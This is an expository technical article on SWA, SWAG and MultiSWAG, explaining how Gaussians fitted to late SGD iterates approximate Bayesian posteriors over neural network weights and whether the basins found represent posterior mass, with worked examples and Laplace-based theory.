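# SWAG and MultiSWAG: flat minima as posterior approximations, and whether the basins found are representative

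## Background: posteriors over weights, basins and ensembles

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) estimates how uncertain a neural network's predictions should be. It fits a Gaussian to the weights that the network passes through late in training, and treats that Gaussian as an approximate Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the training data. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) proposed MultiSWAG, which mixes several such Gaussians from independent training runs. The mixture can stand in for the posterior only if the regions where training ends are representative of the regions where the posterior has its probability.

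Bayesian neural networks go back to work by David MacKay and Radford Neal in the 1990s, when such networks were the state of the art. Networks then grew to millions of parameters, and the exact methods of that period came to require too much computation for ordinary use.

### From a training loss to a posterior

Those adjustable numbers are the network's weights, written as one vector $w$. Given an input $x$, such as a photograph, a classifier outputs a probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ for each possible label $y$. Training starts from random weights and changes them to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network fits $n$ labelled examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a short step downhill. The learning rate sets the length of the step, and one pass through the training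 data is an epoch. Each batch gives a slightly different slope, so the weights keep jittering even near a minimum of the loss.

For classification the loss is typically

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is small when the network gives high probability to the correct labels. The second, weight decay, penalises large weights.

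Bayes' rule turns this loss into a statement about probability. The posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ is proportional to the likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels under $w$, times a prior $p(w)$, which describes the weights before any data. Take a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight. Its negative logarithm is $\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and choosing $\sigma^2 = 1/(n\lambda)$ gives

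$$-\log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = n\,L(w) + \text{constant}.$$

The weights with the lowest loss therefore have the highest posterior density. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) gives the same identity for any penalty that comes from a prior. Statisticians call the lowest-loss weights the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) still uses SGD with weight decay to approximate it.

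With $n = 50{,}000$ training examples and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the implied prior has an ordinary standard deviation of 0.2 per weight. But because the loss is multiplied by $n$, a gap of only 0.001 in the loss between two settings of the weights becomes a ratio of $e^{50}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$, in posterior density.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, is equivalent to adding a squared penalty to the loss for standard SGD, but not for adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Most SWAG experiments use SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Maddox and colleagues argue that weight decay still amounts to a vague, Gaussian-like prior in that case, so the posterior is a little less precisely specified than the formula suggests.

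### Averaging over the posterior

A MAP estimate is one point. Many other settings of the weights fit the training data about as well and disagree on new inputs, and a Bayesian prediction uses all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw .$$

This is the Bayesian model average, in which every setting of the weights contributes its own prediction in proportion to its posterior probability. The integral has no closed form for a neural network. A grid is hopeless too, since ten values per weight in a network of a million weights would mean $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations. Researchers instead take $S$ settings $w_1, \dots, w_S$ and average their predictions:

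$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s).$$

If the S weight settings are drawn independently from the posterior, the typical error falls as $1/\sqrt{S}$, however many weights there are. Getting such draws is hard. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over the loss surface and samples the posterior exactly in the limit of a long run. Physicists developed it in the late 1980s, and Neal then applied it to neural networks. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 specialised processors and report that a single draw can take tens of thousands of epochs. An ordinary training run on the same kind of image data takes a few hundred.

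Everyone else therefore uses a few weight settings found with less computation. Wilson and Izmailov defend this by arguing that two settings that compute nearly the same function are redundant in the average, so a few well-chosen, differing ones may approximate the integral better than the same number of random draws. This is a reasonable argument about efficiency, but chosen settings, unlike random draws, are not guaranteed to represent each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

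### Density and mass

Each region contributes to the integral according to its posterior mass, which is the density multiplied by the volume over which it extends. Suppose a network has a single weight whose posterior consists of two rectangular bumps. The narrow bump has density 10 over an interval of length 0.02, so its mass is 0.2. The broad bump has density 1 over an interval of length 0.8, so its mass is 0.8. A perfect optimiser would end in the narrow bump because its density is higher, but four out of five random draws from the posterior would come from the broad one.

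Volume matters far more when there are more weights. A region twice as wide as another in each of 100 directions has $2^{100}$ times its volume, roughly $10^{30}$, which more than makes up for the factor of $5 \times 10^{21}$ that a loss gap of 0.001 produced above. A real network has far more than 100 directions, so a small difference in either width or loss can determine which region has more posterior mass, and intuition is a poor guide to which difference has the larger effect.

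Density and volume also trade off within a single region. Betancourt (2017), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, explains that density is highest at the peak but almost no volume lies there, so most of the mass sits in a thin zone between the peak and the far tails, called the typical set. Speagle (2019), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods*, shows that as the dimension of a Gaussian grows, nearly all draws fall in a shell well away from the centre. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each of a million dimensions, the shell has a radius of about 1,000. The best-fitting weights are therefore very unlike a typical draw, even one from their own neighbourhood.

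Probability mass is also more dependable than density because, as Betancourt notes, rescaling the weights changes density and volume in opposite directions but leaves their product, the mass, unchanged.

### Basins, flatness and deep ensembles

The loss surface of a neural network has many basins, which are regions of low loss around a training solution. The usual test for whether two solutions share a basin is to check whether the loss rises along the straight line between them. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes networks from different random starts as reliably ending in different basins. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained small image classifiers from different random starts and found that the final weight vectors were almost at right angles to each other. The networks' predicted labels also differed much more than those of snapshots from a single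 run.

Fort and colleagues review earlier studies that found curved paths of low loss between solutions whose straight line crosses a barrier. Whether two solutions share a basin therefore depends partly on whether the test allows curved paths. Different weights can also compute the same function. Reordering the hidden units of a layer, for example, changes $w$ but not the predictions, so every basin has a vast number of exact copies. An approximation to the Bayesian model average can omit these copies without error, but it may be quite inaccurate if it omits a basin whose networks make different predictions.

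Flatness describes how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution. Near a minimum, a step of length $d$ in a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along its eigenvectors, so small eigenvalues mean a wide basin. Wilson and Izmailov argue that flat regions occupy so much of a high-dimensional space that they dominate the Bayesian model average. This is the main reason for expecting SWAG to find a useful region, since its training schedule favours flat ones.

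A deep ensemble is the simplest way to use more than one basin. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe:

1. Start $M$ copies of a network from different random weights; five is the recommended default.
2. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples differently.
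3. Average the predicted probabilities, counting every copy equally.

They presented this as a non-Bayesian alternative, and it became the standard that other methods try to match. Wilson and Izmailov reinterpret it as a rough Bayesian model average in which one point represents each basin. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) objects that the members all sit at local peaks of the density, so the ensemble does not converge to the posterior even with unlimited members. In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) reply in effect that an ensemble is an exact Bayesian average if the prior is a set of point masses learned from the training data. The mathematics is sound, but that prior is not the Gaussian prior that weight decay corresponds to, and the result does not show whether an ensemble resembles the posterior that SWAG is meant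 to approximate.

### Scoring the predictions

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from accuracy and two other scores on test data. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum, or more often the average, of $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$ over test examples. A correct label given probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the NLL sharply. Only the true probabilities minimise the expected NLL. Because the negative logarithm is convex, averaging several networks' probabilities never gives a worse NLL than the average of their individual NLLs, so some gain from ensembling is guaranteed whether or not the networks represent the posterior.

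Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

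Lower is better for both ECE and NLL, but ECE is the weaker measure. A classifier that ignores its input and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 has an ECE of zero, even though its NLL of 2.3 per example is no better than guessing. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, add that ECE depends on the choice of bins. They also note that recent networks are often better calibrated than the overconfident ones Guo and colleagues studied, so gains over a 2017 baseline may overstate what a method offers now.

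A good test score is also weak evidence that an approximation is close to the posterior, because the posterior itself may predict badly and an approximation can score better by departing from it. Wenzel and colleagues sampled the posterior of a 20-layer image network and found that it predicted worse than one network trained by SGD. Sharpening the posterior by raising it to a power greater than one improved its predictions, which is called the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of the effect with HMC and attributed it largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Cheng and colleagues left augmentation out and still saw the effect with some approximation methods, most clearly with those that fit an independent Gaussian to each weight.

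### Three senses of "representative"

MultiSWAG places one Gaussian in each basin that training reaches and gives the Gaussians equal mixture weights. How well this mixture represents the posterior depends on whether each Gaussian matches the posterior's shape inside its basin, whether training reaches the basins that hold most of the posterior mass, and whether the basins it reaches should count equally.

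Basin $k$'s share of the posterior mass, $m_k$, can differ from the probability $r_k$ that a training run ends there. If all runs get equal mixture weights, the basin's total weight is $r_k$ on average, which is correct only if $r_k = m_k$. Otherwise, each run that ends in basin $k$ would need a weight proportional to $m_k / r_k$, and both numbers are hard to measure. Reweighting also cannot restore a basin that no run has found. If one basin holds 90% of the mass but each run has only a 10% chance of ending there, an ensemble of five runs misses it 59% of the time.

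The phrase "wide but less probable" is ambiguous for the same reason. It can describe a basin with lower posterior density but a large volume, like the broad bump in the one-weight example. Such a basin may well hold most of the posterior mass, in which case only its individual points are less probable. The phrase can also describe a wide basin that SGD seldom reaches from its random starting points. "Less probable" then refers to the chance of reaching the basin, which doesn't determine its posterior mass.

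## How SWA, SWAG and MultiSWAG work

All three methods begin with ordinary SGD training and change what happens near its end. The simplest, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), returns the average of the weights that SGD visits, and the other two build on it.

### SWA: averaging the last part of a training run

An ordinary training schedule lowers the learning rate towards zero, so the jitter of SGD dies out and the weights settle at one point. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, keep the learning rate high instead and average the weights that result:

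1. Train the network in the usual way, for the full number of epochs or about three quarters of it. The result is the pretrained solution.
2. Continue SGD from there at a constant and fairly high learning rate.
3. At the end of each epoch, update a running average, $\bar w \leftarrow (n\bar w + w)/(n+1)$, where $w$ is the current weight vector and $n$ counts the vectors already in the average.
4. After the last epoch, take the average as the final network and recompute its batch-normalisation statistics with one pass over the training data.

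Step 4 is easy to forget. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using their mean and standard deviation over the data. During training, these statistics are updated for the networks SGD visits. The averaged weights define a network that never ran during training, so the extra pass is needed to compute its statistics.

SWA also works with a cyclical learning rate. The rate falls linearly over a few epochs and then jumps back up, and SWA averages only the weights at the low point of each cycle. Each of these networks is better on its own than those from a constant rate, but a constant rate explores more of the weight space.

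Averaging helps because SGD at a high learning rate keeps moving around a region of good solutions without reaching its centre. In a space of millions of dimensions, nearly every iterate (the weight vector at one step) lies near the edge of that region, just as nearly every draw from a high-dimensional Gaussian lies in a shell around the mean. Averaging the iterates partly cancels their deviations from the centre. If 100 iterates were independent, their average would lie ten times closer to the centre than a typical iterate. Iterates from neighbouring epochs are correlated, so the gain is smaller, but it can still be large. Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from a random start at a fixed learning rate. The individual iterates classified about 65% of test images correctly, and the average of the weights from epoch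 140 to epoch 300 classified 81.7% correctly.

The SWA solution lies in the same basin as the end point of ordinary SGD, and measurements suggest it is in a flatter part of that basin. Its training loss is often slightly higher than at the SGD end point, so it is not the MAP estimate. If a basin has a steep wall on one side and a gentle slope on the other, the average of the iterates falls on the gentle side of the lowest point.

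### How SWA differs from Polyak-Ruppert averaging

Averaging SGD iterates is much older than SWA. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces it to David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990. Polyak-Ruppert averaging comes from convex optimisation, where the loss has a single valley, and it uses a learning rate that decays to zero. In that setting, Polyak and Juditsky proved that averaging achieves the best convergence rate of any stochastic gradient method. SWA has no such guarantee, because the loss of a neural network is not convex and SWA keeps the learning rate high, so the iterates never converge.

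Before SWA, some practitioners combined a decaying learning rate with an exponential moving average of the weights, which counts recent weights most. Izmailov and colleagues found that this performed about as well as ordinary SGD. SWA differed in using a high learning rate and an equally weighted average. Later variants include latest weight averaging (LAWA), which averages only a rolling window of the most recent checkpoints. According to *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, averaging reduces noise and might substitute for lowering the learning rate.

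The high learning rate is essential for SWAG. If the rate decayed, the spread of the iterates would shrink to zero however wide the basin is, and a Gaussian fitted to them would have almost no width.

### One averaged network in place of a local ensemble

Averaging weights is not the same as averaging predictions, but the two come close when the iterates are close together. Let $f(w)$ be the probability that the network gives to one class on one input, and let $\Delta_i = w_i - w_{\text{SWA}}$ be the distance of iterate $i$ from the average of $T$ iterates. A first-order expansion gives

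$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} f(w_i) = f(w_{\text{SWA}}) + \nabla f(w_{\text{SWA}})\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Delta_i + O(\Delta^2),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest of the distances. The $\Delta_i$ sum to zero by construction, so the middle term vanishes and only a second-order difference remains. Two individual iterates, in contrast, differ from each other to first order.

Izmailov and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100 with fast geometric ensembling, which averages the predictions of snapshots from one training run with a cyclical learning rate. The network with averaged weights chose the same label as the ensemble on 95.26% of test images, while consecutive snapshots agreed on at most 87.33%. Evaluating the averaged network once per image therefore reproduces most of a local ensemble's predictions.

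SWAG samples weights from a Gaussian centred on $w_{\text{SWA}}$, so their deviations also average to zero. By the same expansion, their mean prediction differs from the SWA prediction only where the predicted probabilities curve noticeably within the width of the Gaussian. If the Gaussian is too narrow, averaging thirty forward passes will reproduce the SWA prediction, which needs only one.

### SWAG: a Gaussian from the same iterates

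SWAG runs the SWA procedure while collecting additional statistics. Maddox and colleagues treat the iterates as if they were samples from a Gaussian and estimate its mean and covariance. Theory gives only conditional support for the claim that this Gaussian resembles the posterior.

For each weight, SWAG keeps a running average of its value and of its square:

$$w_{\text{SWA}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i, \qquad \overline{w^2} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i^2 ,$$

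with the squares taken separately for each weight. The mean square minus the squared mean is the variance, so the diagonal covariance is

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \operatorname{diag}\bigl(\overline{w^2} - w_{\text{SWA}}^2\bigr).$$

The SWAG-Diagonal variant uses a Gaussian with only this diagonal covariance. It treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent a direction in which many weights move together.

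A full covariance matrix would capture such directions, but it has one entry for every pair of weights. A wide residual network with 36.5 million weights would need about $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ entries. SWAG instead stores the last $K$ deviations,

$$D_i = w_i - \bar w_i ,$$

where $\bar w_i$ is the running mean after $i$ iterates, and places them side by side as the columns of a deviation matrix $\hat D$. This matrix gives a covariance of low rank, which means that it has spread in at most $K$ directions:

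$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\,\hat D \hat D^{\top}.$$

SWAG computes deviations from the running mean because the final mean is not available until training ends. This does little harm in practice. In the main image experiments of Maddox and colleagues, with 140 iterates and $K = 20$, the running mean already covers 121 iterates when SWAG computes the first deviation it keeps.

The approximate posterior adds the two covariances and halves the sum:

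$$q(w) = \mathcal N\Bigl(w_{\text{SWA}},\ \tfrac12\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The factor of one half is needed because both matrices contain the variance of each weight, so the plain sum would count it twice. But the covariance between two different weights appears only in $\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$, so the factor wrongly halves it. Along a direction in which very many weights move together, SWAG's variance is therefore only about half that of the stored deviations.

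To draw a sample, SWAG takes two vectors of independent standard normal numbers, $z_1$ with one entry per weight and $z_2$ with $K$ entries, and computes

$$\tilde w = w_{\text{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2 .$$

Each entry of $z_1$ shifts a single weight, while each entry of $z_2$ shifts all the weights along one of the stored deviations. The computation never forms the full matrix, so the compute it needs grows only in proportion to $K$ times the number of weights. For a prediction, the user draws $S$ such networks, recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics of each one, and averages their predicted probabilities. Maddox and colleagues found that skipping the batch-normalisation step made the NLL significantly worse.

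Like SWAG, stochastic-gradient samplers use the path of SGD, but they inject extra noise at each step and let the learning rate decay. They produce a list of samples, while SWAG produces a Gaussian from which new samples can be drawn with very little compute.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, SWAG collects four iterates, and $K = 3$.

| Iterate | Weights | Running mean | Deviation |
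|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| 3 | (4, 5) | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
| 4 | (2, −1) | (2, 2) | (0, −3) |

The SWA mean is (2, 2). The mean squares are $(4+0+16+4)/4 = 6$ and $(9+1+25+1)/4 = 9$, so the variances are $6 - 4 = 2$ and $9 - 4 = 5$. The last three deviations form the columns of $\hat D$:

$$\hat D = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac12 \hat D\hat D^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & 7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

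Adding the diagonal part and halving gives the SWAG covariance:

$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & 7 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 1.25 \\ 1.25 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For one sample, suppose the random numbers are $z_1 = (0.5, -0.4)$ and $z_2 = (-1, 0.5, 1)$. The diagonal term is $(\sqrt{2}\times 0.5,\ \sqrt{5}\times(-0.4))/\sqrt2 = (0.5, -0.63)$. The low-rank term is $\hat D z_2/\sqrt{4} = (2, -1)/2 = (1, -0.5)$. The sampled network has weights

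$$\tilde w = (2, 2) + (0.5, -0.63) + (1, -0.5) = (3.5,\ 0.87).$$

The ordinary sample covariance of the four iterates has variances of 2.67 and 6.67 and a covariance of 2.67. SWAG's variances are close to these (2.25 and 6), but its covariance is less than half as large (1.25), so the correlation between the weights drops from 0.63 to 0.34. Part of this gap comes from the running mean, because there are only four iterates, but most of it comes from the factor of one half, which affects large networks in the same way.

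### MultiSWAG and MultiSWA

A single SWAG Gaussian covers one basin at most. Wilson and Izmailov therefore train $M$ networks from different random starts, as in a deep ensemble, and fit a SWAG Gaussian at the end of each run. Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, write out the resulting approximation, an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians:

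$$q(w) = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal N\bigl(w;\ \bar w_m,\ \Sigma_m\bigr),$$

where $\bar w_m$ and $\Sigma_m$ are the SWA mean and the SWAG covariance of run $m$. The mixture weights are all $1/M$, and no step of the procedure estimates how much posterior mass each basin holds.

To make a prediction, MultiSWAG draws $S$ networks from each of the $M$ Gaussians and averages all $MS$ predictions. Wilson and Izmailov draw 20 from each, so a mixture of ten Gaussians gives an ensemble of 200 networks.

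To see how this relates to a deep ensemble, multiply every $\Sigma_m$ by a number $\varepsilon$ and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. Each Gaussian collapses onto its mean, all samples from it become identical, and the prediction turns into

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal D) \approx \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \bar w_m).$$

Wilson and Izmailov proposed MultiSWA, a deep ensemble whose members are SWA solutions, for users who cannot run hundreds of forward passes. An ordinary deep ensemble uses the end points of standard SGD runs instead. MultiSWA is a sensible shortcut because, by the earlier expansion, one SWA network approximates the average prediction of the iterates around it.

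Fort and colleagues had already suggested ensembling averages of SGD iterates. Wilson and Izmailov consider the learning-rate schedule the crucial practical difference from their own method, because the SWA schedule favours flat regions of the loss.

### Costs

SWA adds almost no computation to training because it updates only one average per epoch. Izmailov and colleagues estimate that it increases memory use by on the order of 10%, since the network's activations take up much more memory than its weights. SWAG stores $K$ deviations, the mean and the mean square, for a total of $K + 2$ vectors the size of the model. The table compares the methods for $K = 20$, with 30 samples for SWAG and ten runs of 20 samples each for MultiSWAG.

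| Method | Training runs | Stored vectors | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD or SWA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Deep ensemble or MultiSWA | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MultiSWAG | 10 | 220 | 200 |

At four bytes per number, one vector for the network with 36.5 million weights takes 146 megabytes, so SWAG needs 3.2 gigabytes and MultiSWAG needs 32. The vectors can be kept in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor, so storage is rarely the main obstacle.

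MultiSWAG takes no longer to train than a deep ensemble of the same size, but each prediction needs twenty times as many forward passes. Each sampled network also needs its own batch-normalisation pass, though the user can run it once and reuse the result. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Maddox and colleagues reduced this computation by running the pass on a random tenth of the training data.

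### Choices the user makes

Several settings affect the width and shape of the Gaussian, and none of them has a value that follows from the posterior alone.

- The learning rate during collection. Izmailov and colleagues usually got the best results with a value between the highest and lowest rates of the ordinary schedule. The example command that Maddox, Garipov and colleagues publish with their code starts at 0.05 and uses 0.01 from epoch 161 onwards.
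- When and how often to collect. The standard SWAG runs last 300 epochs and collect once per epoch after epoch 160. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues collected four times per epoch for ten epochs, and for language models they averaged after every batch, which they found much better than once per epoch.
- The rank $K$. They used 20 for images and 10 for language models. In one test on CIFAR-100, an average of 30 samples reached the accuracy of SWA even at low rank.
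- The number of samples $S$. About three samples matched the NLL of the SWA solution in a test on a wide residual network, and accuracy became stable at about 30.
- The scale of the covariance. Values below 1 worked better than 1 in their tests, and 0.5, the factor in the formula, worked best over several repetitions.
- The number of runs $M$, for MultiSWAG. Wilson and Izmailov used up to ten. Grinwald and colleagues also used ten Gaussians, but estimated predictions from only 50 samples.

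The learning rate is the hardest of these choices to reconcile with a Bayesian interpretation. A higher learning rate spreads the iterates out more and so widens the Gaussian, but the posterior depends only on the data, the network and the prior. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the learning rate and suggest choosing the rate by NLL on held-out data. Tuning the Gaussian's width this way is reasonable for getting good predictions, but it doesn't show whether the width matches the posterior's.

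Software defaults can change the method too. For SWA, PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.swa_utils* provides a class for the averaged model, a learning-rate schedule and a function that updates batch normalisation. For SWAG, TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.methods.swag* multiplies the summed covariance by a scale that defaults to 1.0, whereas the published formula uses 0.5. The default therefore gives twice the published covariance, which makes the standard deviations about 41% larger. The code also imposes a minimum variance on every weight and draws 16 networks by default, so two results labelled SWAG may come from noticeably different Gaussians.

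### The predictive integral as the target

Wilson and Izmailov present MultiSWAG as a way to approximate the integral that defines the Bayesian model average, not to draw samples from the posterior. They write that an accurate prediction does not require "even a faithful approximation to the posterior".

Any practical method in effect replaces the posterior with a set of point masses. Ordinary training uses one, at the MAP estimate, and simple Monte Carlo uses $S$ of them at random locations. This is the reason for their view, mentioned earlier, that a few well-chosen parameter settings can do better than random draws.

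They support this by calculating how well ten independent draws estimate the mean of a Gaussian centred at zero, with standard deviation 1 in each of $10^7$ dimensions. The average of the draws has a length of about $\sqrt{10^7/10} = 1{,}000$, although the true mean is zero. Draws from a narrower Gaussian would give a closer estimate, and a single point at the centre would be exact.

The calculation is correct, but the conclusion depends on which quantity one averages. For example, the mean squared length of the draws is $10^7$. An average over ten exact draws would typically fall within about 0.01% of that value, while the point at the centre gives zero. Concentrating the points helps with quantities that are nearly linear in the weights, but can fail badly with quantities that depend on the weights' spread. Predictive uncertainty depends at least partly on that spread, so the example doesn't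 show that a narrow approximation is good enough for a neural network.

Their case for covering several basins is stronger. They argue that predictions vary much more between basins than within one, so a point in a new basin improves the average more than another point in an old one. After many training runs, sampling within the basins already found takes less compute than further runs for the same improvement. MultiSWAG applies this reasoning by adding samples within basins without adding training runs. The size of the benefit depends on how much predictions vary within a basin, and the diagram illustrating the argument is a sketch that isn't based on measurements.

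Taking the integral as the target also changes what "representative" means. Let $p_k$ be the average prediction within basin $k$ and $m_k$ its share of the posterior mass. If MultiSWAG has found each of the $M$ basins once, it computes $\sum_k p_k/M$, while the exact average is $\sum_k m_k p_k$. Suppose there are two basins with 90% and 10% of the mass. Equal mixture weights cause no error on an input where both basins give a class probability 0.8. But if the larger basin gives 0.8 and the smaller gives 0.2, the exact average is 0.74 and MultiSWAG gives 0.5. Wrong mixture weights therefore cause the largest errors on inputs where the basins disagree, which are the inputs people want an uncertainty estimate for.

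## Theory: why a flat basin should hold more posterior mass

The SWA schedule favours flat basins, but MultiSWAG never measures their posterior mass. A short calculation shows how flatness and mass are related.

### The Laplace estimate of a basin's mass

Let $\hat w$ be the weights with the highest posterior density in a basin, and let $H$ be the Hessian of the negative log posterior at that point. The negative log posterior is $nL(w)$ plus a constant, so $H$ is $n$ times the Hessian of the training loss. The slope is zero at $\hat w$, which gives, to second order,

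$$p(w \mid \mathcal D) \approx p(\hat w \mid \mathcal D)\,\exp\!\Bigl(-\tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^{\top} H\,(w-\hat w)\Bigr).$$

Along the eigenvectors of $H$, this function is a product of $d$ one-dimensional bell curves, where $d$ is the number of weights. The curve for eigenvalue $h_i$ has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{h_i}$ and area $\sqrt{2\pi/h_i}$. Multiplying the areas gives the Laplace estimate of the basin's mass:

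$$m \approx p(\hat w \mid \mathcal D)\,\frac{(2\pi)^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}} .$$

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so at a given peak density, lower curvature means more mass.

Suppose basin A has $e^{10}$ times the peak density of basin B (about 22,000 times) but is 20% narrower in each of 100 directions. The basins are alike in every other direction. Then

$$\frac{m_A}{m_B} = e^{10} \times 0.8^{100} \approx e^{10 - 22.3} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-6}.$$

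Basin A holds about 4.5 millionths of B's mass, even though its loss is 0.0002 lower with 50,000 training examples. If A were narrower in only 44 directions, it would hold slightly more mass than B. The flatter basin is therefore certain to hold more mass only when the peak densities are equal.

In the formula, a basin's mass depends on the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues, but researchers often report the largest eigenvalue or the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. Take two basins with two weights each and equal peak density, one with eigenvalues 1 and 1, the other with 1.99 and 0.01. The second basin has the same trace and a larger top eigenvalue, yet it holds about seven times as much mass.

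Small errors in estimating the width multiply across directions, just as small differences in width do. If the estimate is 1% too large in each of a million directions, the estimated mass is too large by a factor of about $10^{4321}$. The Laplace formula helps explain why width matters, but it's nearly useless for calculating the relative masses of two real basins.

### The Occam factor and description length

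The same integral has been used for longer to compare whole models. The evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the training data, averaged over the prior. In an exchange quoted in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay describes the evidence as the best-fit likelihood times the Occam factor. The factor is named after Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. MacKay (2003) argues that the evidence reflects this preference even without a prior bias towards simple models, because a simple model makes precise predictions, while a complex one spreads its probability over many possible data sets.

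Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, apply the Laplace estimate to a network with a Gaussian prior. In the notation used here, where the prior has standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight, the contribution of one basin to the evidence is

$$Z \approx e^{-nL(\hat w)} \prod_{i=1}^{d} \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{h_i}} .$$

The product is the Occam factor. Each term is the width of the posterior in one direction divided by the width of the prior. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the data narrow it to 0.02, that direction contributes a factor of 0.1. A direction that the data do not constrain contributes a factor of 1, so extra weights do not reduce the Occam factor unless the fit depends on their values. A basin's posterior mass is its $Z$ divided by the sum of $Z$ over all basins, so the Occam factor ranks basins within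 one network just as it ranks different models.

In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* reached a similar preference for flat minima using the principle of minimum description length, which favours the model that allows the shortest description of the data and the model together. A flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe because its weights can be rounded, while those of a sharp minimum must be given precisely. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a box around the solution within which the error stays tolerable, with half-width $\Delta w_i$ for weight $i$, and take $\sum_i -\log \Delta w_i$ as the number of bits needed to describe the weights.

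In the example above, basin B is 25% wider than A in 100 directions, which saves $100 \log_2 1.25 \approx 32.2$ bits. A's better fit saves $10/\ln 2 \approx 14.4$ bits. B's net saving of 17.8 bits gives the same factor as before, $2^{-17.8} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The two accounts agree here because the narrower directions line up in both. In general they differ, because the box, whose edges are parallel to the weight axes, misses a long valley that runs diagonally.

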